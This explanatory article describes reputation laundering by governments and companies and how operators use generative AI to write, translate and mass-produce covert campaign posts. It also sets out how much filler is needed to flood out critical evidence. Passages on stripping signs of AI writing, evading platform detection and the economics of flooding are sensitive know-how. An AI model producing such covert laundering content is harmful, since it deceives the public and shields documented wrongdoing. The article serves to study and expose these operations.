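# AI-generated reputation laundering by companies and governments

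## What reputation laundering is

Bell Pottinger, one of Britain's largest public relations firms, collapsed in 2017 over a campaign in South Africa that portrayed its clients, the wealthy Gupta family, as victims of a conspiracy (Mayne 2024, *What's the Risk?*). The Guptas were business allies of President Jacob Zuma, and *The Rise of Kleptocracy* (Cooley, Heathershaw and Sharman 2018) describes the campaign as an effort to deflect attention from him.

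Reputation laundering is the use of favourable messages or associations to make an actor's documented wrongdoing less visible, less believed or less damaging. The actor may be a company, a government, an official or a rich individual, and the messages usually come from someone else. The term borrows from money laundering, in which criminals pass money through ordinary-looking businesses until its origin is hard to trace. Reputation launderers use newspapers, charities and universities in a similar way, until people associate the actor with those institutions instead of the wrongdoing.

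### Kleptocrats and their helpers

Much of the scholarship on reputation laundering comes from the study of kleptocracy, a system in which a ruling elite siphons off state funds and controls the profitable businesses. In a 2018 article, Cooley and colleagues argue that today's kleptocrats launder both money and reputations abroad. By their account, a corrupt ruler who sided with the West during the Cold War could expect Western governments to ignore the theft, and German companies could claim tax deductions for foreign bribes until 1998. Attitudes changed in the 1990s. Transparency International began ranking countries by perceived corruption in 1995, and a series of anti-corruption treaties followed. Rulers who wanted to bank, invest and buy homes in London or New York now had to look respectable there. The article defines reputation laundering as "minimizing or obscuring evidence of corruption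 and authoritarianism" in the kleptocrat's home country and rebranding the kleptocrat as an "engaged global citizen".

The clients are mostly rulers, their relatives and the businesspeople who depend on them, but governments also buy the service for a whole country. Matyakubova (2027) studies Uzbekistan as such a case in *Kleptocratic Reputation Laundering and State Crime*. According to *Waking up to Reputation Laundering as a Mechanism for Transnational Kleptocracy* (Aten, Prelec and colleagues, 2022), a set of essays from the National Endowment for Democracy, the Uzbek government courted prestigious media with the story of a "new" Uzbekistan, and *The Economist* named Uzbekistan its country of the year for 2019 although repression remained a serious problem. This does not prove that the campaign led to the award.

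Clients rely on public relations firms and consultants to write the messages, place them and make introductions. Tony Blair's consultancy, which reportedly asked £5.3 million a year, helped Kazakhstan's government shape its response to foreign criticism after a 2011 crackdown on protesting oil workers killed at least fourteen people. An American agency helped AsiaUniversalBank, the largest bank in Kyrgyzstan, recruit three former United States senators to its board. It also recommended a risk consultancy, whose reports found no major cause for concern about money laundering. After the country's leadership changed, an independent audit found that the bank was a vehicle for money laundering. Mayne writes that nothing suggests the agency, the senators or the consultancy knew.

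Reputation launderers can gain respectability by associating with universities and charities. Saif Gaddafi, son of the Libyan dictator, gave £1.5 million to the London School of Economics through a charity, months after the school had awarded him a doctorate. The school's director later resigned over the scandal. Gulnara Karimova, daughter of Uzbekistan's then president, ran a foundation whose partners included the Louvre, the British Council and a breast-cancer charity.

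Lawyers arrange visas and property purchases, and they also threaten critics. These different services can reinforce one another. The oligarch Dmitry Firtash sued the *Kyiv Post* for libel in Britain and allegedly cited donations to Cambridge University as proof of the connection with the country that a foreigner needs to sue for libel there. The court dismissed the case. But Aten and colleagues point out that winning is often not the goal, because the cost of a defence can be enough to intimidate a small newsroom.

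Most reputation laundering is legal. John Heathershaw, summing up a later study for the University of Exeter, calls the strategies "neither illicit nor marginal". The evidence consists largely of case studies, which show who hired whom much better than what the client got for the money. Mayne, for instance, found no concrete evidence that a rich donor had directly changed what a British university teaches or studies, though self-censorship is plausible and would be hard to detect.

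### Three questions

Mayne admits that "reputation laundering" is hard to define exactly and that the term suggests something "more shadowy, disreputable or unethical" than ordinary public relations.

1. Is there documented wrongdoing? A court judgment, an audit, a regulator's finding or solid published evidence will do. A conviction is too much to ask, since the courts of a kleptocracy seldom convict the people who run it.
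2. Does the message work to hide or outweigh that record?
3. Does the campaign conceal who is behind it, or what it is for?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the case is clear. Ordinary public relations has no record of wrongdoing to bury, and its professional codes forbid concealing the client. Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations, for example, tells members never to deliberately hide that they represent a client, though membership is voluntary and only about one in three British firms belongs to either of the two professional bodies. A company that recalls a dangerous product and defends itself under its own name is doing crisis communication. The wrongdoing is on record and the statement may well soften it, but everybody can see who is speaking and why.

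Unlike reputation laundering, a smear campaign targets someone else's reputation. Cooley and colleagues call this "black PR" and treat it as related to laundering. Campaigns often combine the two, as when Bell Pottinger promoted the Guptas and also tried to undermine journalists who asked about the campaign.

The questions deliberately leave out whether the message is false, because every sentence in a laundering campaign can be true. After a 2008 conviction made the financier Jeffrey Epstein a registered sex offender, he paid consultants to change the search results for his name. According to TribLive, they built websites about his interest in science and philanthropy and boosted the search results of other people named Jeffrey Epstein, including a hair transplant doctor and a former chief financial officer of Oracle. The doctor was real, and so was the money for science, which Epstein used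 to cultivate scientists, as experts told Michigan Public (2026) in *Philanthropy is a 'significant form of power.'* The consultants also invented a sports-loving "pseudo Jeffrey Epstein", but they hardly needed to, since someone could read a whole page of accurate results and never learn of the conviction.

A true detail can also mislead. In 2020 Angolan prosecutors accused Isabel dos Santos, daughter of the former president, of mismanaging and embezzling $1 billion from the state oil company, which she denies. Her public relations firms then publicised a fake passport that really was in the prosecution's file and bore the signature of the film star Bruce Lee. Dos Santos said it had served as proof for seizing her assets, and the BBC, Forbes and Bloomberg carried the story. A week later a court ruled that it had not based its decision on the passport, but Mayne notes that few outlets reported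 the ruling.

Some cases, such as paid articles, remain disputed. In 2023 an academic reported that a public relations firm had offered money from Uzbekistan's government for an article on the country's progress. Such an article could be laundering unless a label says who paid for it, in which case it fails the third question and counts as advertising. "Sportswashing", the use of sport to improve a government's image, is harder to classify. The government typically puts its own name on the team or tournament, so only its purpose is open to argument, and outsiders have to infer that.

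When the senators joined AsiaUniversalBank's board, many people already regarded the Kyrgyz president's son, a friend of the bank's chairman, as corrupt, but the audit came later. The appointments look like a bank buying prestige if judged only on what was known then, and like laundering if the audit is taken into account.

Some campaigns have no known client. Allauigan (2026), in *Soft imagery, alternate realities*, counted 77 Facebook posts of AI-made "tribute art" to Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. The posts peaked in May 2025, two months after Duterte's arrest on an International Criminal Court warrant. Captions passed the images off as works that ordinary Filipinos had made from coconut shells, or as gifts from foreign admirers, and one post drew 290,000 likes. The use of AI and the deception are well documented, but no sponsor has been identified. Some of the pages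 earned money from Facebook's advertising programme, so the motive may have been advertising income.

### Image repair theory

Communication scholars studied how the accused defend themselves long before anyone wrote about kleptocrats' publicists. The standard account is image repair theory, which Benoit (1997) applied to companies in crisis. In this theory, an accusation consists of two claims, that the accused is responsible for something and that it is offensive. A defence can dispute either claim, and Benoit sorts the defences into five strategies.

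- **Denial** rejects responsibility, flatly or by shifting the blame to someone else.
- **Evading responsibility** admits the act but plays down the accused's part in it. The retailer Sears, accused of charging for unneeded repairs, called them inadvertent.
- **Reducing offensiveness** works on how bad the act looks. Exxon, after its tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, stressed its swift and competent response (Benoit calls this bolstering) and the small number of animals killed (minimisation). The accused can also relabel the act, appeal to a higher goal, compensate the victims or attack the accuser.
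- **Corrective action** promises to repair the damage or prevent a repeat, as AT&T did when it promised better service.
- **Apology**, which Benoit calls mortification, admits fault and asks forgiveness. AT&T did that too.

Reputation laundering relies mainly on reducing offensiveness, especially by bolstering the client's image with galas, named professorships and articles about a reforming government. Launderers also use denial, preferably from a third party who seems to have no stake, and they attack accusers, a tactic that overlaps with smear campaigns. Corrective action appears mostly as a boast, for instance when a kleptocrat's agents advertise the client's anti-corruption credentials. Apology is nearly useless because it means naming the act and the person responsible, which draws attention back to what the campaign is trying to hide.

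The theory also leaves out much of what launderers do. It covers cases where a known speaker answers an accusation the audience has already heard. Pushing a conviction off the first page of search results influences people who have not heard about it, without answering any accusation.

Researchers disagree about which strategy works best even for companies that defend themselves openly. An experiment in *Prescribing versus describing* compared all five strategies in one product-safety crisis and found that reducing offensiveness gave the company the best reputation ratings. In *No Excuses*, Bagley, Stein and colleagues use their own data to argue for apology and corrective action. Neither result transfers directly to a campaign whose audience doesn't know it is seeing a defense.

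### Terms

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or video on request. The kind that produces text, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is called a large language model (LLM).

Three older terms overlap with reputation laundering. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people think or decide while hiding who is behind it. A laundering campaign that hides its sponsor is an influence operation, but many influence operations have nothing to do with reputation, such as attempts to swing an election. Greenwashing means making an organisation or product look better for the environment than the evidence supports. Companies often do it in their own advertisements, and it becomes laundering when the green message covers for documented damage. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous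 public support. The Duterte tributes would be astroturfing if somebody ran the pages for a client.

A sockpuppet is an account run under an invented or borrowed identity. *AI 'expert' exposed* (Vanguard, 2026) describes one example, "Dr Manuel Godsin", a commentator who praised Russia in African newspapers. Godsin's biography listed a Norwegian doctorate that investigators could not trace and a master's degree in a subject that the named university does not offer. The portrait belonged to a man in St Petersburg. ChatGPT wrote articles under Godsin's name, but the identity relied on conventional forgery.

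### What held campaigns back

Before generative models, a campaign had to pay people to write for it. Epstein's campaign is unusually well recorded because the United States Justice Department released the emails and invoices. The consultant Al Seckel called the job "laborious work". One contractor received at least $22,500, and a team in the Philippines spent the autumn of 2010 building links to the friendly websites so that they would rank higher, according to *Jeffrey Epstein hired a Philippine-based team to wipe out his criminal past*, by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH. The campaign served one man and used one language. A specialist whom Allauigan interviewed about the Duterte pages estimated that AI lets a small operation do what once took a team of fifty.

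Campaigns in foreign languages cost more to run, and cheap translation exposed some of them. As recently as 2026, a website promoted by Russian operators referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that alliance of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition. OpenAI, which reported the phrase in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), judged it to be a machine translation from a Slavic original.

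Believable personas were also scarce, and the quick way to create them was to copy real people. *Bell Pottinger "incited racial hatred" in South Africa* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2017) identified dozens of Twitter accounts that amplified the Gupta campaign's message while imitating the names, pictures and biographies of real users. Investigators can look for the original profiles behind such copies. It remains unclear who ran the accounts. *Report fingers Bell Pottinger in 'white monopoly capital' campaign* (TimesLIVE, 2017) describes a law firm's review that held Bell Pottinger's team primarily responsible for the campaign's strategy and content. The review did not find that the team ran the accounts.

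The last obstacle was distribution, which meant getting the message onto the first page of Google, into a newspaper or in front of enough followers. Generating the text with AI does not remove this obstacle. The Russian operators who promoted the "Svetofor" website wrote their social media posts with ChatGPT. Typical posts drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

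## Writing favourable messages at scale

Generative models now write much of the text in covert campaigns, while people still choose the message, supply the accounts and answer to the client. AI companies can see this division of labour best, because they can read an account's prompts before banning it and then search the web for the text it produced.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that resembles reputation laundering. Argentina arrested Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, in 2025. Accounts that very likely operated from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay then used ChatGPT to write articles and comments that praised Rudnev, denied any wrongdoing and criticised the Argentinian legal system. The user in Pakistan had ties to a for-hire operator. The case doesn't meet every test for laundering because OpenAI names no client and the accusations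 against Rudnev were still allegations.

OpenAI's reports give a partial view, because they cover only operators who were caught using its own service. One user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described teams working with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. OpenAI could not confirm this.

### From the brief to the progress report

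Some users asked ChatGPT for help with the instructions for their campaigns. The user in Pakistan had been told that each fake account should post 20 times a day, with daily updates, and asked for help carrying this out. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, including advice on making the fake accounts look convincing.

AI can also help operators find clients. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for sale and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no evidence that the proposed work was carried out.

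Campaigns have often pasted one human-written message across many accounts, a method that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls CopyPasta. With an AI model, the operator can generate variants of the message instead. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese users who asked for comments in bulk, with short character limits and a colloquial tone. They also asked for cartoons about American tariffs, specifying that President Trump could appear in them but Xi Jinping could not.

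The Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under six different accounts. The most viewed drew more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed drew 57 on an account with 827. Since all the tweets came from one batch, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write them.

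Long articles take more human work. In the operation behind the invented "Dr Manuel Godsin", the user passed on edits and detailed feedback in Russian, which the user said came from a manager. Several operators also tried to hide signs of AI writing by asking for text without em dashes or removing the dashes afterwards. A Ghanaian website published one article left garbled by the missing dashes.

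Operators use AI models to write and illustrate posts for fake personas. Staff at a private Chinese company that probably worked for provincial governments had ChatGPT write as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States, draw comic strips for these personas, and add text to stock images of the electricity market. But a model cannot give an account a history. One Facebook page in the Godsin operation was called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", which suggests that the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Accounts are also a major concern in the Chinese company's work reports, which discuss backups and how to keep Facebook from noticing that the accounts work together.

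Translation is the clearest case of the model replacing a paid specialist. The Rudnev campaign used it to turn Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish, and the Rybar user prompted in Russian for posts in English and Spanish. The model only helps with text that operators run through it, though. The operators behind the "Svetofor" website used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for a Telegram channel called American Observer. The channel's description, which promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", reads as if it was written without a model.

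Replies make a post look as if people care about it. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", that generated posts and then the comments underneath them. The Rudnev campaign did the same with its articles. It also targeted the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had reported on Rudnev, by posting complaints under the magazine's posts about music, which puzzled at least one reader.

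Operators may save the most time by using AI for the last step, the report to their client or boss. The operators of "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own operation. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that ran a Russian campaign in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. The reports covered wage scales, hiring and firing, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

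Such reports are weak evidence of success, because the people who write them want to look good. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Reports that contain unflattering numbers are more believable. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or about three in a thousand, had received over 300 shares or comments.

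### What the text costs

If a person needs one minute to write a short post, a campaign of 650,000 posts would take about 10,800 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $5 an hour, the writing would cost about $54,000.

AI companies charge developers by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. At 60 tokens a post, the campaign needs 39 million tokens. Prices differ widely between models and change often. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens of output, the text costs $390. It would cost $39 at $1 per million and $1,170 at $30. Prompts add little if one prompt yields many posts. A 300-token brief that produces 20 posts adds 15 tokens to each.

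The wage and the token price are both guesses, but no reasonable change in either would close the gap between the two totals. Other costs fall much less. Checking each post for five seconds would take about 900 hours and, at $5 an hour, cost more than ten times as much as generating the text. Operators therefore have a strong reason to skip the checking, and some clearly do, since fragments of their prompts appear in published articles.

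Posting is also a bottleneck. At the Rudnev campaign's rate of 20 posts a day, a thousand fake accounts would need more than a month to publish everything, and platforms would be removing accounts during that time. The $390 is less than 0.1% of the $600,000 a year in the Rybar proposal.

A minute per post also understates the labour that went into human campaigns. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its peak around the 2016 American election. Those pieces included blogs, memes and fake personas as well as short comments. Even so, 400 people working full time would have spent about 16 hours on each piece, so most of the payroll probably went to work other than typing.

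### More output, uneven quality

The best evidence of how using an AI model changes a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its purpose was to smear others, mainly by making invented stories about Ukrainian corruption look credible, but like a reputation launderer, it needed a steady supply of plausible articles.

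Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the site copied stories from a few outlets, largely the American site *The Gateway Pundit* and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the outlet's name. From that date a model rewrote stories from a wider range of sources, including Fox News. The researchers could date the switch because some of the model's notes were left in the published articles. One note said that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated the article. Others showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards NATO or a slant in favour of Donald Trump. The notes also showed that the model had scored stories for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose among them.

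After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier months before September. The researchers chose that baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch, and comparing with that slower period would have exaggerated the effect.

They also reported that the articles covered more ground, but this finding is shakier. They used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics and calculated the entropy of the mixture,

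H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i in the article. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the mixture evens out. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is like going from an article that gives a twelfth of its space to a second topic to one that gives it a sixth. The calculation therefore measures how mixed the average article is, and a site could publish on many more subjects without the number moving at all. A separate classifier did find much more about guns and crime after the switch, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

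To measure quality, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, chosen from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

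The study covers one site, and the researchers cannot rule out that something else changed in September 2023. The operation had been stealing finished articles before it used the model, so the study does not compare AI with staff writers. With the model, the operators could take a story from almost any source and give it the slant they wanted, without readers trusting the result less.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, and found that AI had increased speed and scale while quality stayed low. The faults included poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. A Chinese-run network of 11 websites republished stories from the state broadcaster CGTN without crediting it, but left the CGTN logo in some thumbnail images. Most of the campaigns reached few people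 outside their own networks. One set of YouTube channels collected 120 million views for its AI-voiced videos, but Graphika judged that many of the comments came from fake accounts.

The sample includes only exposed campaigns, and sloppy ones are easier to expose, so it may overstate how common low quality is. The two studies also measure different things. Wack and colleagues asked people to read the articles, while Graphika looked at how many people saw and reacted to such material. An article can convince anyone who opens it and still have almost no readers.

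Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the newest assessment, runs into 2026 and suggests that some operators no longer prioritise volume. It analysed inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, between 5,000 and 11,000 per country each year. From 2024 to 2026, the accounts halved their number of posts. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled on the Russian side and doubled on the Chinese side, and the median pro-Russian account went from two languages to six. Typical accounts still received only one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, each with tens of thousands of followers, drew many more reactions per post and wrote much of what the rest of the network reposted.

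Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis, studied a single platform, and took the growing number of languages as evidence of AI translation. Still, the halving is hard to reconcile with the idea that making text easier to produce must lead to more of it. The company suggests that operators want to avoid bot detection and stand out among low-grade AI material.

Two other reports from 2026 show that AI-generated content can find an audience. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) documents more than 300 accounts and channels with AI-made commentators or deepfakes of real ones, which attracted views and subscribers. Graphika could not identify who ran them, and the motive may have been advertising money. The Iranian operators in OpenAI's October 2026 report used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets,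 one with almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but hardly anybody reacted to them.

### Ordinary press releases use AI too

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of sentences that language models wrote or substantially changed in 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations. Its method produces estimates for a whole body of text and does not classify individual documents.

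| Source of press releases | Estimated share of text from models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Newswire | about 24% | September 2024 |
| PRNewswire | about 16.5% | September 2024 |
| United Nations country teams | 13.7% | third quarter of 2024 |

These are shares of text, so they do not measure how many releases contain some machine writing. The method attributed to models 2 to 3% of the corporate text written before ChatGPT's release, and in tests on mixtures with a known share of machine writing, its estimates were also two or three points too high at these levels. But it misses machine writing that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound. The figures are also two years old, and the share has probably grown since.

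Signs that a model wrote a text are poor evidence that the text launders anyone's reputation. Suppose one press release in a thousand tries to bury wrongdoing, and that models write all of those and 24% of the innocent ones. About one in 240 machine-written releases would then be trying to bury wrongdoing. That is about four times the share among all releases but still small, even though the example assumes that every launderer uses AI and that the detector never errs.

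Many launderers don't use AI to write their messages, or use it only in a minor role. Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of the influence operations OpenAI had disrupted by May 2024 relied on AI text alone. The Russian campaign in Latin America, which OpenAI rated the most consequential it had disrupted, got most of its original material from local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. An investigator who looked only for machine-written text would have missed much of it. A message is objectionable if it conceals facts about the company's or government's record or about who sponsored it, and a human writer can conceal both.

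### Theme and variations

Producing messages at scale makes them repetitive, a weakness investigators can use whether or not they can tell who or what wrote each post. *Rwandan election content* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a network that praised Rwanda's ruling party before an election. Its posts were "theme and variations", with so many short comments on the same few points that they often shared wording and structure. A model can produce more variations of a short message than a tired employee can, but the number of ways to phrase it is limited, so the posts become more alike as the model produces more of them.

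For example, if every post has to name the client, mention an achievement, express approval and end with a call to action, and the model has ten wordings for each part, it can produce 10,000 different posts. A campaign of 650,000 would use each of them 65 times on average. Real models also vary sentence structure, which raises the number of possible posts, but a strict brief lowers it again. Doubling the number of posts also creates about four times as many pairs that might match.

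An operator can make a page look more natural by covering a wider range of topics. The Rudnev campaign, for example, filled its fake newspapers with short articles on general Argentinian news. But those articles do not promote the client.

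## Drowning out a disclosure

Flooding means publishing so much other material that a given piece of information becomes hard to find. Articles that never mention the client can help, because they take up space that evidence against the client might have filled. The evidence stays online, but flooding succeeds if fewer readers come across it, whether or not they believe or like the new material.

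### The Chinese government's commenters

The best-measured example predates generative models. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that people who secretly posted for the Chinese government hardly argued at all, although most journalists and scholars had assumed that their job was to argue with the government's critics. Chinese internet users had long suspected that the government hired people to pose as ordinary citizens online, and called them the "50 cent party" after the fee they supposedly earned per post.

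The evidence came from two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China, which an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, and the researchers extracted 43,757 posts. Employees of more than 200 government agencies had written nearly all of them, apparently without a fee or the use of bots. The researchers read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that defended the government in an argument or taunted a foreign country. They estimated statistically that about 80% of the full set was what they call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14% offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

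One district might be unusual, so King and colleagues looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties. They picked accounts that had reacted to the county government's posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and that had ten followers or fewer. Cheerleading made up 64% of those accounts' posts. They then wrote to a sample of the suspected commenters, praised their comments and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of those who answered, 59% said yes, compared with 57% among commenters known from the leak and 19% among randomly chosen users.

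The national estimate of 448 million posts a year is much rougher. The leak contained 30,215 posts from one year but covered only 202 of the 1,031 accounts of this type that the researchers found in the district. They therefore multiplied by about five to get 154,216 posts, or 0.53 per internet user, then scaled this up to the province and from there to the country. The ratio rose to 0.73 because the first step implies about 20 million internet users in the province and the second uses 14.7 million. Applying Zhanggong's ratio directly to all of China would give about 328 million posts. Both totals assume that the whole country resembles one district.

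About 212 million of the 448 million posts went to commercial platforms, where they made up roughly one in 380 of the some 80 billion posts that year. (The article's figure of one in 178 comes from dividing all 448 million by the 80 billion.) So few posts could not hide anything if they were spread evenly over the year, but the commenters posted in bursts, several of them right after events that might have led to protests. Just after riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated three popular posts about the violence at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts to its superiors, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan.

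King and colleagues infer from the timing and content of the posts that the aim was to change the subject, though they could not measure how many readers the posts distracted. They also doubt that the government was trying to dilute criticism, since a post about martyrs doesn't change the balance of opinion on any disputed issue. They think the government tolerates a good deal of complaint and mainly fears crowds in the street. A reputation launderer differs from such a government because the complaint itself does the damage.

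### A tax on information

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, regards flooding as a form of censorship. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) distinguishes it from fear, which deters people with punishment, and from friction, which makes information slower or harder to reach. Flooding also slows readers down, because they have to get past the other material first. In an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts called this kind of censorship a "tax on information". People who really want the information can still get it, but most are busy and not very interested in politics, so a little extra effort is enough to put them off.

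Google's decline in China shows how little inconvenience it can take to turn people away from a source of information. After the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, the government slowed its services, and Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter to 3% in three years. Many of the young people Roberts interviewed had moved to Chinese services without knowing why Google was slow. Competition from the Chinese search engine Baidu may explain some of the loss, and the case concerns only slower access to information, not drowning it out with other content.

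To test flooding itself, Roberts collected every article that 17 provincial Chinese newspapers published in 2012, identified subjects on which many of them ran near-identical text, and searched Google for phrases from that text. Phrases that more newspapers shared appeared on more web pages, including on the foreign blogging site Blogspot. So repetition probably spreads a message, although newspapers may also coordinate most on subjects that bloggers would have discussed anyway. The test did not measure whether people read less about other subjects.

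Governments have good reasons to prefer flooding to deletion. Roberts explains in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018) that visible censorship signals that there is something to hide and can send people looking for it (the Streisand effect). Flooding is also easier to use in a democracy, where free-speech laws restrict punishing or blocking speech but protect publishing more of it. Companies also use flooding. Roberts's dissertation describes Chinese officials and companies that paid public relations firms for favourable posts, and some also paid internet companies to delete criticism.

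### How much filler it takes

A simple model gives a sense of the quantities. Suppose that a share q of the items available to a reader contains the evidence, and that the reader looks at k items chosen at random. Each item lacks the evidence with probability 1 − q, so all k items lack it with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of meeting the evidence at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

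The table gives this chance when 50 items contain the evidence.

| Items in total | Reader who sees 10 items | Reader who sees 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 65% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

The first 500 filler items reduce a casual reader's chance of finding the evidence more than the next 1,000 do. Once the evidence is rare, that chance, P, is roughly k times q, so each further doubling of the total number of items halves it.

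Flooding hardly hinders a prosecutor or a journalist who is searching for the evidence, since someone who looks at 600 of the 10,000 items has a 95% chance of finding it. It affects people who would otherwise have noticed the story in passing. That fits Roberts's remark to Chen that this sort of censorship tends to fail in a crisis, when people fear for their safety and look harder. People also improve their chances by sharing what they find. If ten people look at ten different items each and tell one another what they found, the group has a 39% chance of finding the evidence, compared with 5% for each person alone.

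Going from 500 to 10,000 items takes 9,500 posts. One person writing a post a minute would need almost four working weeks. At the post length and the $10 token price assumed earlier, a model would write them for less than six dollars. But to hold the casual reader's chance at 5%, the flooder must add about 200 items for every new critical one. A story that real people keep sharing therefore soon becomes laborious to bury, because somebody still has to post the items even if the text is nearly free.

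The model assumes that platforms show users random items. The most important way real platforms differ is that the pool of items depends on whether a reader is scrolling or searching. In a general feed, a football post may take the place of a news story. A search for a scandal by name returns only matching posts, so a flooder who wants to reach people searching for it has to use the scandal's name or hashtag.

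Ranking by engagement makes flooding harder, because posts with few likes and shares sink to the bottom unless the campaign fakes reactions too. Ranking by recency favours whoever posts fastest. Hervada (2025) reports in *Rwanda Classified* that in February 2025 a single pro-Rwandan account posted 40 tweets in 11 minutes under one hashtag. If genuine users had been adding two posts a minute, almost two thirds of the newest posts would have come from that account. Spread over a week, the same 40 tweets would have made almost no difference.

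A third route is through trending lists, which show fast-rising hashtags to people who follow none of the accounts using them. The lists are short, so a manufactured hashtag can displace a real one. In Kenya, protesters against a tax bill drew millions of engagements and views with #RejectFinanceBill2024. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a network of accounts that soon afterwards appeared to coordinate in boosting hashtags that promoted the bill and attacked the protesters. Hired influencers in Kenya had used the same method before generative models became common.

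### Rwanda, 2024

On 28 May 2024 Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based network of investigative journalists, began publishing "Rwanda Classified" with 17 media organisations. It examined the death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali in a suspicious road collision, and the surveillance and harassment of President Paul Kagame's critics abroad. It also identified Rwandan soldiers who had died in eastern Congo, where Rwanda's government denied supporting the M23 rebel group. In June, United Nations experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in Congo.

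Rueckert and Pfenniger (2024), in *In the West and online, Rwanda's influence machine keeps churning*, found that Rwanda had hired at least a dozen public relations firms and lobbyists in the United States and Britain. One American agency received $50,000 a month to "negate" the idea that Rwanda was a failed state. The Rwandan government did not answer the journalists' questions about its human rights record and denied the investigation's allegations.

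Researchers at Clemson University then noticed a wave of posts on X attacking the investigation under its own hashtag, #RwandaClassified. They traced the posts to at least 464 accounts, which had published more than 650,000 messages since January. The full analysis is in Wack, Linvill and Warren's *Old Despots, New Tricks* (2024), which Morgan Wack summarised for The Conversation in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024). Some messages tried to discredit the reporters and their outlets. Others praised the government or changed the subject, often to sport. Rwanda sponsors Arsenal, Bayern Munich and Paris Saint-Germain, and the accounts often brought up these clubs when people criticised Rwanda's role in Congo, according to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024).

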